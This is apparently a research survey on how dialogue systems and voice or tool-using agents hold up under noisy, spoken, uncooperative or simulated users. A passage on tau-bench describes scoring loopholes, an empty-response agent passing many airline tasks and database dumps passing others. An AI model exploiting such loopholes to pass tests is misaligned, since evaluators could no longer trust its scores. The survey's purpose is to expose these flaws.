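All five agents answered the caller's question, but most then left out a large part of the report. He et al. suggest one cause is that an agent sends its audio faster than the caller hears it, so it may treat everything it has sent as heard and skip what the caller missed.

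The paper's headline result is that no agent reports all the results in more than 55 percent of cases after a request change, which is lower than these figures. GPT Realtime 1.5 scores 75 to 80 percent on each of the three kinds of change, so the 55 percent seems to count only scenarios in which it succeeded with all three. The audio had no background noise, and every caller used the same synthetic voice, so poor sound doesn't explain the failures. Differences in how the companies' interfaces deliver tool results may explain some of them. Grok's, for example, requires all results before the agent can start its report.

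### Which stage does each benchmark score?

Ivry and colleagues sort benchmarks by how much of the handling of a spoken request they test, from the sound to the completed task. CHiME-7 is at one end and tests speech recognition. VoiceBench scores the answers to spoken questions, Audio2Tool scores the tool calls that a spoken request should produce, and *Pardon?* scores whether a model asks for missing information. The rows for DSTC10, DSTC11, SpokenWOZ and Joi-Bench-Task below extend their scheme.

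| What the benchmark scores | Benchmark | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the words | CHiME-7 | Whether an agent could finish a task with them |
| Recording the details | DSTC10, DSTC11, SpokenWOZ | Whether the system would query a doubtful name |
| Answering well | VoiceBench | Whether the agent takes the right action |
| Choosing the tool and its inputs | Audio2Tool | Whether the call works and completes the task |
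| Timing of turns and tool calls | Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 | Whether the timing holds up when real services are slow or fail |
| Asking for clarification | *Pardon?* | Whether the answer rescues the task |
| Reporting results after changes and interruptions | Joi-Bench-Task | Whether the agent copes with noise |
| Completing the task | τ-Voice, EVA-Bench | Whether the result holds for other tasks and sounds |

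A low score in a noisy test could have other causes, so the same agent has to attempt the same task with and without noise to show the effect of noise. Ivry and colleagues cite one such comparison, by Laskar and others, in which added noise changed the accuracy of tool calls only modestly. That agrees with τ-Voice, where noise had the smallest effect of the three difficulties.

Their own proposal, TRACE, makes this comparison and also checks the agent's actions along the way. An agent that orders a parcel to fifty Oak Street, cancels it and then orders one to fifteen Oak Street reaches the goal, but TRACE counts the task as failed because the first order was wrong. An agent that guesses the right number without asking also fails. So far, Ivry and colleagues have illustrated the method only with invented results.

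### Speaking to a language model or typing to it

Many people now dictate to language models through tools that rewrite what they say before sending it. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, know of no earlier study that measured how much this rewriting harms performance. They compared its effects with those of ordinary transcripts and typing errors on five small open models. The test questions came from mathematics, programming and multiple-choice exams, so the study did not test conversation or tasks such as booking. A language model or a fixed rule rewrote each question as someone might have said or typed it, and the study used no audio.

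| What the model receives | Change in accuracy, relative to clean text |
|---|---|
| Casual speech | −7.4% |
| Casual speech with the fillers deleted | −7.6% |
| Prepared speech | −4.1% |
| Speech tidied by a language model | −7.0% to −8.1% |
| Speech compressed by a language model | −24.1% |
| Clean text with fillers added | −4.4% |
| Typing errors, average of six kinds | −3.0% |

Deleting "um" and "like" from the transcript does not help, so the main problem seems to be the looser structure of spoken sentences. Having a language model tidy the transcript doesn't help either. Compression does by far the most harm, partly because it changes the meaning of some questions. On questions that a language model judged to have kept their meaning, the loss from compression was 14.9 percent. The rewriter was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so a commercial dictation tool may do better.

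Scores were 6 to 7 points lower with spoken input than with typed input in mathematics and programming, where the model has to construct an answer, but there was no clear difference in multiple choice. Extra time to reason recovered nearly all the loss from typing errors but none of the loss from casual or prepared speech.

An agent that builds a tool call from a caller's words also has to construct its output, so it might have the same problem, but Hu and colleagues did not test this. Replacing words with others that sound the same lowered performance by only 0.4 percent, but their rule allowed at most three replacements per question and never changed numbers, where errors matter most in a booking.

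## Do results on simulated noise hold for real users?

Nearly all the noise described so far came from programs, language models or paid writers. A few studies tested systems with real people instead. On one early set of spoken requests, BERT lost more than four times as many points as it did under LAUG's simulated noise. A 2026 agent also succeeded less often with people than with most simulated users.

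### 240 requests from real speakers

Liu and colleagues checked LAUG against real speech. They took 120 combinations of one to three dialogue acts from the MultiWOZ test set and asked people to express each combination in two ways. The speakers recorded themselves on their own computers, with whatever noise was around them. DeepSpeech2, the recogniser that LAUG also uses, transcribed the 240 recordings, and annotators checked the labels.

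| Model | Training data | Clean text | LAUG's four test sets, average | Real speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 93.40 | 86.95 | 65.22 |
| BERT | With perturbed sentences | 93.32 | 91.06 | 69.12 |
| MILU | Original | 91.33 | 84.28 | 63.55 |
| MILU | With perturbed sentences | 91.39 | 88.64 | 66.77 |

BERT's F1 falls by an average of 6.5 points across LAUG's four simulated-noise test sets and by 28.2 points with real speakers. LAUG's speech test is a closer comparison than that average, because every real request went through a speech recogniser. BERT scores 82.35 on that test, still 17 points higher than with real speakers.

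Training on perturbed sentences raises BERT's score by about 4 points on both kinds of test. Liu and colleagues conclude that LAUG improves real-world robustness, which seems right, but the gain recovers only 14 percent of the loss on real speech, compared with 64 percent of the loss on simulated noise.

They also sorted BERT's errors by cause:

| Cause | Original training | With perturbed sentences |
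|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording | 21 | 20 |
| Features of speech | 14 | 11 |
| Noise | 12 | 10 |
| Not a robustness problem | 14 | 14 |
| *Errors with several causes* | 12 | 11 |
| *All errors examined* | 48 | 44 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to errors with several causes, since each of LAUG's methods tests one kind of difficulty separately. This can only be part of the reason, because only a quarter of the errors had several causes and the rest had one.

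Unfamiliar wording was the most common cause of errors, and the extra training barely reduced these errors. BERT detected no request in one speaker's question, "How much should I pay for the train ticket?", before or after the extra training, though it did learn to recognize "seventeen o'clock" as a time. LAUG's paraphrases may not vary the wording enough to fix this, because the model that generates them was trained on sentences from MultiWOZ.

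The set has only 240 utterances, so the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The 28-point loss is certainly real, but the 4-point gain is less certain, though MILU's similar gain on the same recordings makes it more believable. Liu and colleagues don't report how many people spoke, and a few strong accents or bad microphones could have lowered the score. The error counts are also puzzling. If 48 of the 240 utterances were completely wrong and the rest right, F1 would be around 80, so the 48 are probably only some of BERT's errors.

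Nobody scored BERT on human transcripts of the recordings, which would have separated the effect of speech recognition errors from the effect of the speakers' wording. Kim and colleagues tested TripPy on human transcripts for DSTC10 and found that it lost most of its score even without recognition errors.

### Does noise explain the gap in DSTC8 and DSTC9?

Peng and colleagues cite two dialogue competitions, DSTC8 and DSTC9, as evidence that systems struggle with real users. For the five teams they chart from each competition, success rates were generally lower when scored by people than when scored on a corpus. In DSTC8 the gap was much smaller for the winner, the only team to use a pretrained GPT-2 model. By DSTC9 most teams had moved to pretrained models, but a substantial drop remained, which Peng and colleagues interpret as a sign that such models are still sensitive to noisy input.

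The chart is consistent with that explanation but isn't a test of it, because several things change at once when people replace a corpus. A person responds to the system's mistakes, so an early error can derail the conversation. A person may also judge success differently from the scoring program. Teams also tune their systems to the automatic score, which tends to inflate it even if the human input is clean.

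To show that noise is responsible, the organisers would have to correct the typos and odd phrasings in the human conversations and see whether the systems then did better. At the least, they would have to sort the failures by cause, as Liu and colleagues did. The winner's small gap is also weak evidence for pretraining, because it comes from one team whose system differed from the others in many ways.

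### People in place of τ-bench's simulated user

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, changed only the user. They recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and gave them the 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Three people attempted each task, using the same written instructions that a simulator gets. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the user. (This is a different Zhou from the one behind *AgentRobustBench*.)

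GPT-4o's behaviour as a user differed from people's in several ways:

| Share of the user's turns with | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| "Please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| An expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "on second thought" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, friendly sentences and volunteered that it had forgotten the order number. It finished in three turns, while the human took eight.

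For each feature, Zhou, Sun and colleagues compute a similarity between the simulator's rate M and the human rate H:

similarity = 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness scores 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100. The researchers average such scores into four groups (style, information, clarification and reactions to errors). They combine these with two other scores, one for how closely the agent's success rates match and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. On the resulting index, one group of people scores 92.7 against the others, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. The features are crude because they rely on word lists and text patterns. A word like "instead" counts as a change of approach whether or not the agent has made a mistake.

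#### How much easier are simulated users?

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. The agent scored higher with most general-purpose models as simulated users than it did with people. The deliberately confusing simulated users in AgentNoiseBench lowered scores on τ²-bench by an average of 7.2 points. The agents and tasks differ, but replacing a cooperative simulator with ordinary people may lower a score more than adding noise to the simulator does.

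Zhou, Sun and colleagues blame the simulators' cooperative manner, which they call an "easy mode", but their own figures show that a simulator can write very differently from a person and still be about as hard for the agent to serve. GPT-4o has one of the least human writing styles, at 31.5 out of 100, yet the agent's success rates with it are the closest to those with people. With tasks grouped by difficulty, the two differ by 9.6 points on average, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people.

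Real customers may be more difficult than these participants, who were playing a role and had no money or travel plans at stake. A GPT-5 judge also screened out conversations in which the participant had not followed the instructions well. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had found acceptable. The screening therefore probably removed some untidy but genuine behaviour, much as DSTC11's filter removed speakers whose words its recogniser transcribed incorrectly.

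A simulator's bias can make an agent look better or worse than it would with real users, depending on the model and the task. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with 3,866 real customer-service chats, mostly on whether the customer left contact details. About 51 percent of the real customers did, but the rate ranged from 5.8 to 79.7 percent when general-purpose models played the customers.

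#### Can a prompt make the simulator more realistic?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, which was simulating the user, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and signs of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with people.

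This problem affects tests that create difficult users through instructions, as TIPER does with its written personas. Extra modules like those of Shim and colleagues give the tester more control over what the simulated user does, but they don't show that real customers do it in the same way or as often.

#### When the customer and the database disagree

After each conversation, participants reported whether the agent had completed the task. They reported success in 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench's scoring marked as failures, and failure or only partial success in 33 percent of those it marked as passes.

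Zhou, Sun and colleagues see this mainly as a weakness of the automatic score, which cannot distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. It may also arise because customers cannot see all of the agent's errors. Someone who is told that a refund is on its way may be satisfied even if the agent refunded the wrong item. Either way, a gap between automatic and human results, like the one in DSTC8 and DSTC9, can arise partly because the two evaluations measure different things.

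### Can anyone tell when a simulator is broken?

Researchers who rely on simulators need a way to detect bad ones. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures of simulator quality could detect ten faults they planted in a simulator. They used records of real people building things like web apps, games and logos with agents. A language model replayed each session as the user, once normally and once with a fault, and the researchers checked whether the measures scored the faulty version lower.

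Of three existing sets of measures, those from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA's detected five. All three missed a simulated user that favoured one agent by excusing its errors. VISTA's and SWE-Together's also missed users who approved broken work, which in a booking test would be like a traveller thanking the agent for a ticket to the wrong city.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own set, which caught all ten:

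| Planted fault | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Comparison with a reference ranking of agents |
| Stays critical even when the work is good | The same comparison, the mix of user actions, and persona |
| Approves broken work | The mix of user actions |
| States every requirement at the start | The mix of user actions |
| Stops too early | Whether the user keeps to the original requirements |
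| Pursues a different goal | Checks of each conversation against the original user |
| Forgets the requirements | Whether the user keeps to the original requirements |
| Writes in another person's style | Persona |
| Switches language | Persona |
| Debugs the agent's code | Persona |

However, a fault counted as caught if even one measure gave a reliably lower average score, and some of the differences were slight. For users who stop too early, the normal version beat the faulty one in 56 percent of pairs, where chance would be 50 percent. The researchers also designed both the faults and the measures, so the measures could still miss faults that nobody thought of.

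The measures do much worse at picking out individual bad conversations. If a tester sets the threshold so that only 5 percent of faulty conversations pass, the best measure passes just 10 percent of normal ones. Measures that score a whole group of simulated users also miss some faults. They detected users approving broken work when every user did it, but not when half or fewer did. Ending conversations early even improved some of these scores, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real people do.

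Totals can also be similar when the simulated user pursues the wrong goal. In one session, a real user wanted a YouTube channel about alternate history. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries instead and asked for a logo to match. The replay still received full marks on both VISTA's measure of goal consistency and SWE-Together's measure of recalled intent.

### The agent that does nothing

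A benchmark's scoring can distort a robustness result even if the simulated user behaves perfectly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for a GPT-4o agent.

The fault lies in tasks that the policy makes impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse, but an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same correct state. Only 6 percent of retail tasks have this problem. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent can pass 2 percent of airline tasks and 3.6 percent of retail tasks by printing the entire database, because the scoring only checks whether the right text appears somewhere in the reply.

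These free passes put a floor under the score. Suppose that an agent faces the 50 airline tasks, of which 19 need no action, and that noise halves its success on the other 31:

| Tasks | Passed, clean | Passed, with noise | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 that need action | 24 (77%) | 12 (39%) | 39 | 50% |
| 19 that need none | 19 (100%) | 19 (100%) | 0 | 0% |
| All 50 | 43 (86%) | 31 (62%) | 24 | 28% |

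The agent has lost half its ability to get things done, but the measured loss is 28 percent. If the floor covers a share f of the tasks and noise doesn't affect them, the measured loss in points is (1 − f) times the loss on the other tasks. This makes the measured loss 38 percent smaller than the loss on those tasks when f is 0.38, but only 6 percent smaller at retail's 0.06.

The distortion gets worse if noise makes the agent give up early. Suppose the agent wrongly grants 5 of the 19 forbidden requests on clean input but, because it gives up early, none under noise. Its clean score is then 38 out of 50 and its noisy score is still 31, so the measured loss is only 14 percentage points.

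It is unclear whether τ²-bench and τ³-bench still have this floor. Running an agent that does nothing on their airline tasks would be a quick way to check, and every robustness test that scores the final database should report that baseline. The original tasks were still in use in 2026. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used all of them and acknowledge that known faults may affect the exact scores. The faults matter less for their comparison between people and simulators, because both groups faced the same tasks.

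### Is it enough to rank systems correctly?

Defenders of simulated tests can reply that scores don't need to be realistic. If a simulator inflates every agent's score by 10 points, the ranking doesn't change, so a company can still choose the best agent.

LAUG offers some evidence that results on simulated noise hold for real users. It compares four systems: BERT and MILU, each with and without the extra training. LAUG's average score gives the same ranking as the results on real speech: BERT with extra training, MILU with extra training, plain BERT, plain MILU. On clean text, plain BERT scores highest. The simulated noise was therefore more informative here than clean text, though four systems is a small sample and some of the gaps on real speech are under 2 points.

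For agents, the most direct evidence comes from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, who compared rankings of nine agents by simulated users with a ranking based on about 1,000 real sessions per agent. They measure agreement with Kendall's τ (no relation to τ-bench):

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

SimulatorArena's simulator agreed best with real users on the ranking of the nine agents, with τ = 0.67, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44, or 26 pairs, although it resembled real users more closely both as a group and in individual conversations. As with GPT-4o on τ-bench, the most lifelike simulator was not the most useful one. The simulator from τ²-bench came fifth of six on the ranking measure, which also accounts for the gaps between agents.

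These rankings come from people building software and designs rather than booking trains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its biases could make the two rankings agree more than they should. The τ-bench study can't be used to compare rankings because its participants used only one agent.

The reply also assumes that the simulator inflates every system's score equally. In DSTC8, the difference between corpus and human scores was much smaller for one team than for the others, and uneven differences like this can change which system ranks first. A simulator that favours one agent can have the same effect, and all three older sets of measures missed this fault.

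Robustness benchmarks are meant to measure how much performance drops, which even a perfect ranking of systems doesn't show. LAUG ranked its four systems correctly but understated BERT's drop by a factor of four. A company relying on that result could choose the right system and still greatly underestimate how often it would fail.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That set can't be very small. Even with 495 conversations per agent, the number in their study, the margin of error on the difference between two agents is about 6 points, which is larger than many of the differences these benchmarks report.

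## Which domains, training settings and perturbations does each benchmark cover, and which does it leave out?

A robustness score reflects only the difficulties in the test. Fifteen benchmarks supply most of the results discussed so far. Together they cover all ten types of perturbation, but twelve of them depend on MultiWOZ or the τ-bench family, and nearly all the material is in English.

| Benchmark | Corpus and domains | Language and speakers | Task scored | Training setting | Source of the perturbations |
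|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's paraphrases (2019) | Queries about weather and alarms | English | Intents and slots | Full-shot | Back-translation and a noisy network, filtered by a model's errors |
| LAUG (2020) | MultiWOZ 2.3; Frames (travel) | English | Dialogue acts | Full-shot | Programs |
| CoCo (2020) | MultiWOZ | English | State tracking | Full-shot | A language model and lists of values |
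| RADDLE (2021) | Four MultiWOZ 2.0 domains; reminders | English, workers in the US | State tracking, responses | Few-shot (50 dialogues per domain) | Workers, synthetic speech, other corpora |
| Amazon suite (2021) | ATIS (flights); SNIPS (voice commands) | English | Intents and slots | Full-shot | Annotators and programs |
| DSTC10 (2021) | Hotels, restaurants and attractions in San Francisco | English, real speech | State tracking, question answering | Trained on other dialogues | Recorded conversations |
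| CheckDST (2021) | MultiWOZ 2.3 | English | State tracking | Full-shot | LAUG's programs, scrambled names |
| SGD-X (2022) | SGD, 20 domains | English | State tracking | Full-shot, with most test services unseen | Workers |
| DSTC11 (2022) | MultiWOZ with new names | English, real and synthetic speech | State tracking | Full-shot | Speech synthesiser, workers |
| Noise-LLM (2023) | RADDLE's sentences; SNIPS | English | Slots | Zero-shot, or examples in the prompt | Workers and programs |
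| SpokenWOZ (2023) | MultiWOZ's tasks and database | English, speakers in four countries | State tracking, responses | Full-shot, some zero-shot | Phone calls |
| Non-collaborative users (2025) | MultiWOZ tasks; τ-bench retail and airline | English | Completed tasks | Mostly zero-shot | Simulated users |
| AgentNoiseBench (2026) | τ²-bench; VitaBench (delivery, in-store services, travel); search | English in τ²-bench | Completed tasks | Zero-shot | A language model |
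| τ-Voice (2026) | τ²-bench retail, airline and telecom | English, synthetic accents | Completed tasks | Zero-shot | Simulated callers |
| TIPER (2026) | τ³-bench; VitaBench delivery | English in τ³-bench | Completed tasks | Zero-shot | A search over simulated users |

In the next table, "yes" means the benchmark has a separate test set or condition for the perturbation. "Partly" means the perturbation occurs in the test, but only mixed with other difficulties. A dash means the perturbation is absent.

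| Benchmark | Rewording | Typing noise | Speech errors | Disfluency | Unseen entity | Changed goal | Out of domain | Changed schema | Uncooperative user | Tool fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| LAUG | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | – | – |
| CoCo | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| RADDLE | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
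| Amazon | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DSTC10 | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | – | – |
| CheckDST | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| SGD-X | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| DSTC11 | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Noise-LLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| SpokenWOZ | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | – |
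| Non-collaborative users | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| AgentNoiseBench | – | – | – | – | – | – | Partly | – | Yes | Yes |
| τ-Voice | – | – | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| TIPER | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |

Some of these marks are debatable. LAUG gets a "partly" for unseen entities because it mixes new names with synonyms and deleted words in one test set. When Liu and colleagues removed the new names from that set, MILU's score rose by 1.2 points, so the names do affect the result. τ-Voice gets a "partly" for disfluency because its callers say "um" and "uh" in every condition, so no comparison isolates the effect of these fillers. A "yes" also doesn't indicate how hard the test is. CoCo and LAUG both get a "yes" for rewording, but CoCo's back-translations are much closer to the original sentences than LAUG's rewordings are.

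### The largest gap in each benchmark

The Amazon suite contains single sentences without dialogue history, so it can't test whether a system understands a user who refers to an earlier turn, as in "let's go with that one". Facebook's paraphrases and Noise-LLM also lack dialogue history.

LAUG includes earlier turns but has no out-of-domain turns, so every user wants something the system can provide. Cho and colleagues deliberately left new goals and inserted turns out of CheckDST, arguing that such changes also bring in new wording and names, which makes it hard to trace a drop in performance to one cause. CoCo changes the goal, but its users always write fluent sentences without typos.

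RADDLE covers five of the ten perturbation types, more than any other benchmark in the table. Its main omission is self-correction, which caused most of the performance drop in LAUG's disfluency test. SGD-X changes only what the developer wrote, not what the user says.

DSTC10 has no recordings about a familiar city, so the effect of spoken style can't be separated from that of new names. SpokenWOZ lacks the corrected transcripts of users' turns needed to measure how much harm speech recognition errors do. DSTC11 compares typed and spoken versions of the same dialogues, but the speakers recorded one turn at a time and could not react to the system's replies.

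Among the agent benchmarks, the tests with non-collaborative users include no tool faults, and TIPER searches only over the user's behaviour. AgentNoiseBench includes both user problems and tool faults but reports them separately in its main results, which therefore don't show how an agent copes when a customer is confused and a search fails at the same time.

τ-Voice does not test what happens when the caller mishears the agent, because its simulated caller receives the agent's words as text. Ray and colleagues reasonably chose this design to keep transcription errors on the caller's side out of the agent's score. On a real call with a bad line, both sides mishear, and a customer may confirm a date that the agent never said.

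### Which perturbations are common, rare or out of date?

The counts below come from the table above. The last column also takes in smaller tests.

| Perturbation | Yes | Partly | Source of the test material | Newest systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 7 | 3 | People and programs | General-purpose models from 2026 |
| Speech errors | 6 | 1 | Real and synthetic voices | Voice models from 2026 |
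| Unseen entity | 4 | 2 | Real names and scrambled letters | Trackers, up to 2024 |
| Typing noise | 3 | 0 | People, and programs using people's misspellings | Small open models, in a 2026 study of intents |
| Uncooperative user | 3 | 1 | Simulated users | Agents from 2026 |
| Disfluency | 2 | 4 | Programs | Voice agents, in a 2026 study |
| Out of domain | 2 | 1 | Older corpora, social media, simulated users | Agents from 2026 |
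| Changed goal | 1 | 0 | A language model | Trackers from 2019 and 2020 |
| Changed schema | 1 | 0 | Workers | Small agents from 2026, with mild changes |
| Tool fault | 1 | 0 | A language model | Agents from 2026 |

Some of the counts overstate the evidence because benchmarks reuse each other's data. CheckDST takes its disfluent sentences from LAUG, so the two "yes" marks for disfluency represent one set of perturbations. Noise-LLM takes its typos from RADDLE, which leaves two separate sources of typing noise. *Noise-BERT* also uses the RADDLE material, so there are more papers on typos than separate collections of typos.

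Among the rare types, changed goals have been tested, but the results are old. Li and colleagues showed that rare combinations of slots hurt trackers from 2019 and 2020, and no benchmark in the table has repeated this with a language-model agent. A benchmark could do so with fairly little work by taking existing agent tasks and changing which details the user asks for.

The results on uncooperative users and tool faults, by contrast, are recent, but programs generated nearly all of the uncooperative behavior and faults. AgentNoiseBench bases its categories on logs of real interactions, but a language model writes the noise. Three of the benchmarks include real disfluent speech, but only mixed with misheard words and unfamiliar phrasing.

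Unseen entities are harder to define for agents, which have no task-specific training set to check a name against. The closest equivalents are arbitrary strings, such as order numbers and email addresses.

### An outside check on the list of types

The ten types come from the benchmarks themselves, so the list would miss anything that all the designers overlooked. Chen and Yu (2022), in *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them*, built their list from conversation data instead. (This is a different Chen from the one behind Bench2Robust.) They sampled 1 percent of the conversations in each of ten corpora, six task-oriented and four general chat, with a minimum of 100 per corpus. Five annotators reviewed each conversation at least twice. On average, 11.2 percent of dialogues contained some noise.

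The taxonomy separates noise in the training data from noise that users produce. Training noise includes wrong labels, inconsistent formats for values ("NYC" and "New York"), and unnatural or incoherent utterances. User noise includes requests outside what the system learned and unclear requests within its scope.

Most of the user noise matches the ten types, but two kinds have no separate test in any of the fifteen benchmarks:

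- **An answer to a different question.** The agent asks which part of town the user would like to eat in, and the user replies that they would like Italian food. The reply is useful, but the agent has to record it and ask about the area again.
- **An irrelevant value.** The user prefers food in the east but mentions living in the south. A tracker could easily record "south" as the area. RADDLE's wordy sentences are longer than the originals, but its workers had no instruction to add a competing value.

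Both seem common in ordinary conversation, and either would be easy to add to a test of state tracking.

The taxonomy covers only text, and it omits tool faults because the corpora it was built from predate agents. It also gives little weight to angry users. Chen and Yu found offensive speech in only 0.2 percent of dialogues and conclude that it is practically non-existent in reality. But most of these conversations came from paid workers with no real problem to be angry about, so a taxonomy based on them can't show how messy conversations with real customers are.

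#### Do wrong labels matter less than dialogue noise?

Chen and Yu also measured how much each category of noise hurts performance. They trained GPT-2 on clean data and again with noise, usually in 10 percent of the data, and compared the scores. They tested each category on four combinations of dataset and task, one of which always uses MultiWOZ.

| Noise | Average loss | Loss on MultiWOZ | Task on MultiWOZ |
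|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped for similar ones | 0.9% | 0.1% | Classifying intents |
| Labels added, missing or partly wrong | 2.2% | 4.9% | State tracking |
| Stock answers from careless annotators | 9.7% | 18.1% | Writing responses |
| Unnatural or incoherent utterances | 8.4% | 9.3% | Writing responses |
| Inconsistent formats for values | 7.9% | 3.4% | State tracking |
| A domain missing from training | 16.3% | 28.9% | State tracking |
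| Paraphrased utterances | 5.5% | 11.3% | Writing responses |

They conclude that models are "quite robust" to the label errors that cleaning algorithms usually target, but suffer from noise specific to dialogue. The averages broadly support this, except that stock answers, a labelling problem, do more harm than three of the four dialogue-specific categories.

The conclusion looks weaker when the task is held constant. When models wrote responses on MultiWOZ, stock answers reduced performance by 18.1 percent, more than incoherent utterances or paraphrases did. In state tracking, wrong labels reduced performance slightly more than inconsistent formats did. The average for inconsistent formats also depends heavily on one corpus of emotional chat, where the loss was 26.8 percent, compared with 3.4 percent or less on the other three.

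Of the dialogue-specific categories, only the missing domain clearly does more damage than label errors. However, Chen and Yu removed a whole domain from the training data and then tested on all domains, which is a far larger change than corrupting 10 percent of the examples. The result is still relevant to coverage because it shows how poorly a score in familiar domains can predict performance in a new one.

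### How many independent tests are there?

Fourteen of the fifteen benchmarks cover travel (trains, flights, hotels or tourist attractions). The exception is Facebook's set of queries about weather and alarms. The restaurant coverage comes mostly from MultiWOZ, and the retail results come from the τ-bench family.

Nine benchmarks depend on MultiWOZ. Eight take their conversations, tasks or database from it, and the ninth, DSTC10, has a tracker trained on it. Four benchmarks use τ-bench or its successors, including the non-collaborative user benchmark, which also uses MultiWOZ. Only Facebook's paraphrases, the Amazon suite and SGD-X use neither.

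Nine studies on one corpus are worth less than nine on different corpora, because they share its quirks. If n results all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is as informative as this many independent results:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine results with a correlation of 0.5 between them are equivalent to 9 / 5, or 1.8, independent results. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but even a moderate correlation removes most of the apparent weight of evidence.

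Quirks of MultiWOZ, such as errors in its labels, can noticeably affect scores. Chen and Yu trained models on two versions of the corpus and tested both on the corrected labels of version 2.4. Training on version 2.0 gave a JGA of 39.8 percent, and training on 2.1 gave 56.5 percent. That 16.7-point difference is larger than the 12.9 points SOLOIST lost to paraphrases in RADDLE. RADDLE uses version 2.0, while LAUG and CheckDST use 2.3, so their scores also differ for reasons unrelated to the perturbations.

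Chen and Yu put wrong, missing or extra labels in 34 percent of MultiWOZ 2.0's conversations, though this is hard to square with their summary, which gives an average of 9.7 percent across the ten corpora and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. They also show that the problem is partly fixable. By removing badly formatted values and doubtful labels, then relabelling what they had removed with a second model, they raised JGA from 39.8 to 58.6 percent. (The improvement of 42.5 percent in their abstract implies a slightly lower score, 56.7.)

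A shared corpus does make perturbation methods easier to compare. CoCo and CheckDST report conflicting results on paraphrases, and because both use MultiWOZ, the likely cause is the rewording method. For the broader claim that dialogue systems are fragile, evidence from other corpora should count for more. Such evidence exists for rewording, misspellings and changed schemas. There is less for new names, and it comes mainly from RADDLE's reminder dialogues and DSTC10's San Francisco dialogues.

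#### Banking, health and public services

SGD has the widest range of domains, including travel, banking, events and media, according to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) explains that most domains contain several services that do similar jobs through different interfaces. *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking* reports that in 77 percent of the test dialogues, the system has to call a service absent from the training data. But SGD-X perturbs only the schema, so this range of domains is available for only one of the ten perturbation types. The other banking results come from τ³-bench, where TIPER's users lowered GPT-5.4's score by an amount that could be due to chance.

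None of the fifteen benchmarks tests questions about symptoms or medicines, or applications for public benefits. The nearest domains are MultiWOZ's hospital and police services, which researchers usually drop. Leaving out health is odd, because Liu and colleagues open their LAUG paper with it, citing a 2018 study by Bickmore and others in which popular voice assistants often failed to understand real health-related requests.

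Results from travel may not transfer to domains such as banking and healthcare. A train booking needs a few short values, most of them from a closed list of stations, days and times. A patient may describe a symptom at length, use the wrong name for a drug, and be unsure when the problem started. Retail is a little closer because the agent has to identify the customer first, using details that banks and clinics also need. Ray and colleagues made retail the main domain for τ-Voice because it depends on collecting such details, including names, emails, order numbers and addresses.

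### Languages, accents and dialects

Nearly everything in the two tables is in English. Outside the tables, CGoDial covers noisy user input and scarce training data in Chinese, and *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* covers typos in six languages, though not in task-oriented dialogue.

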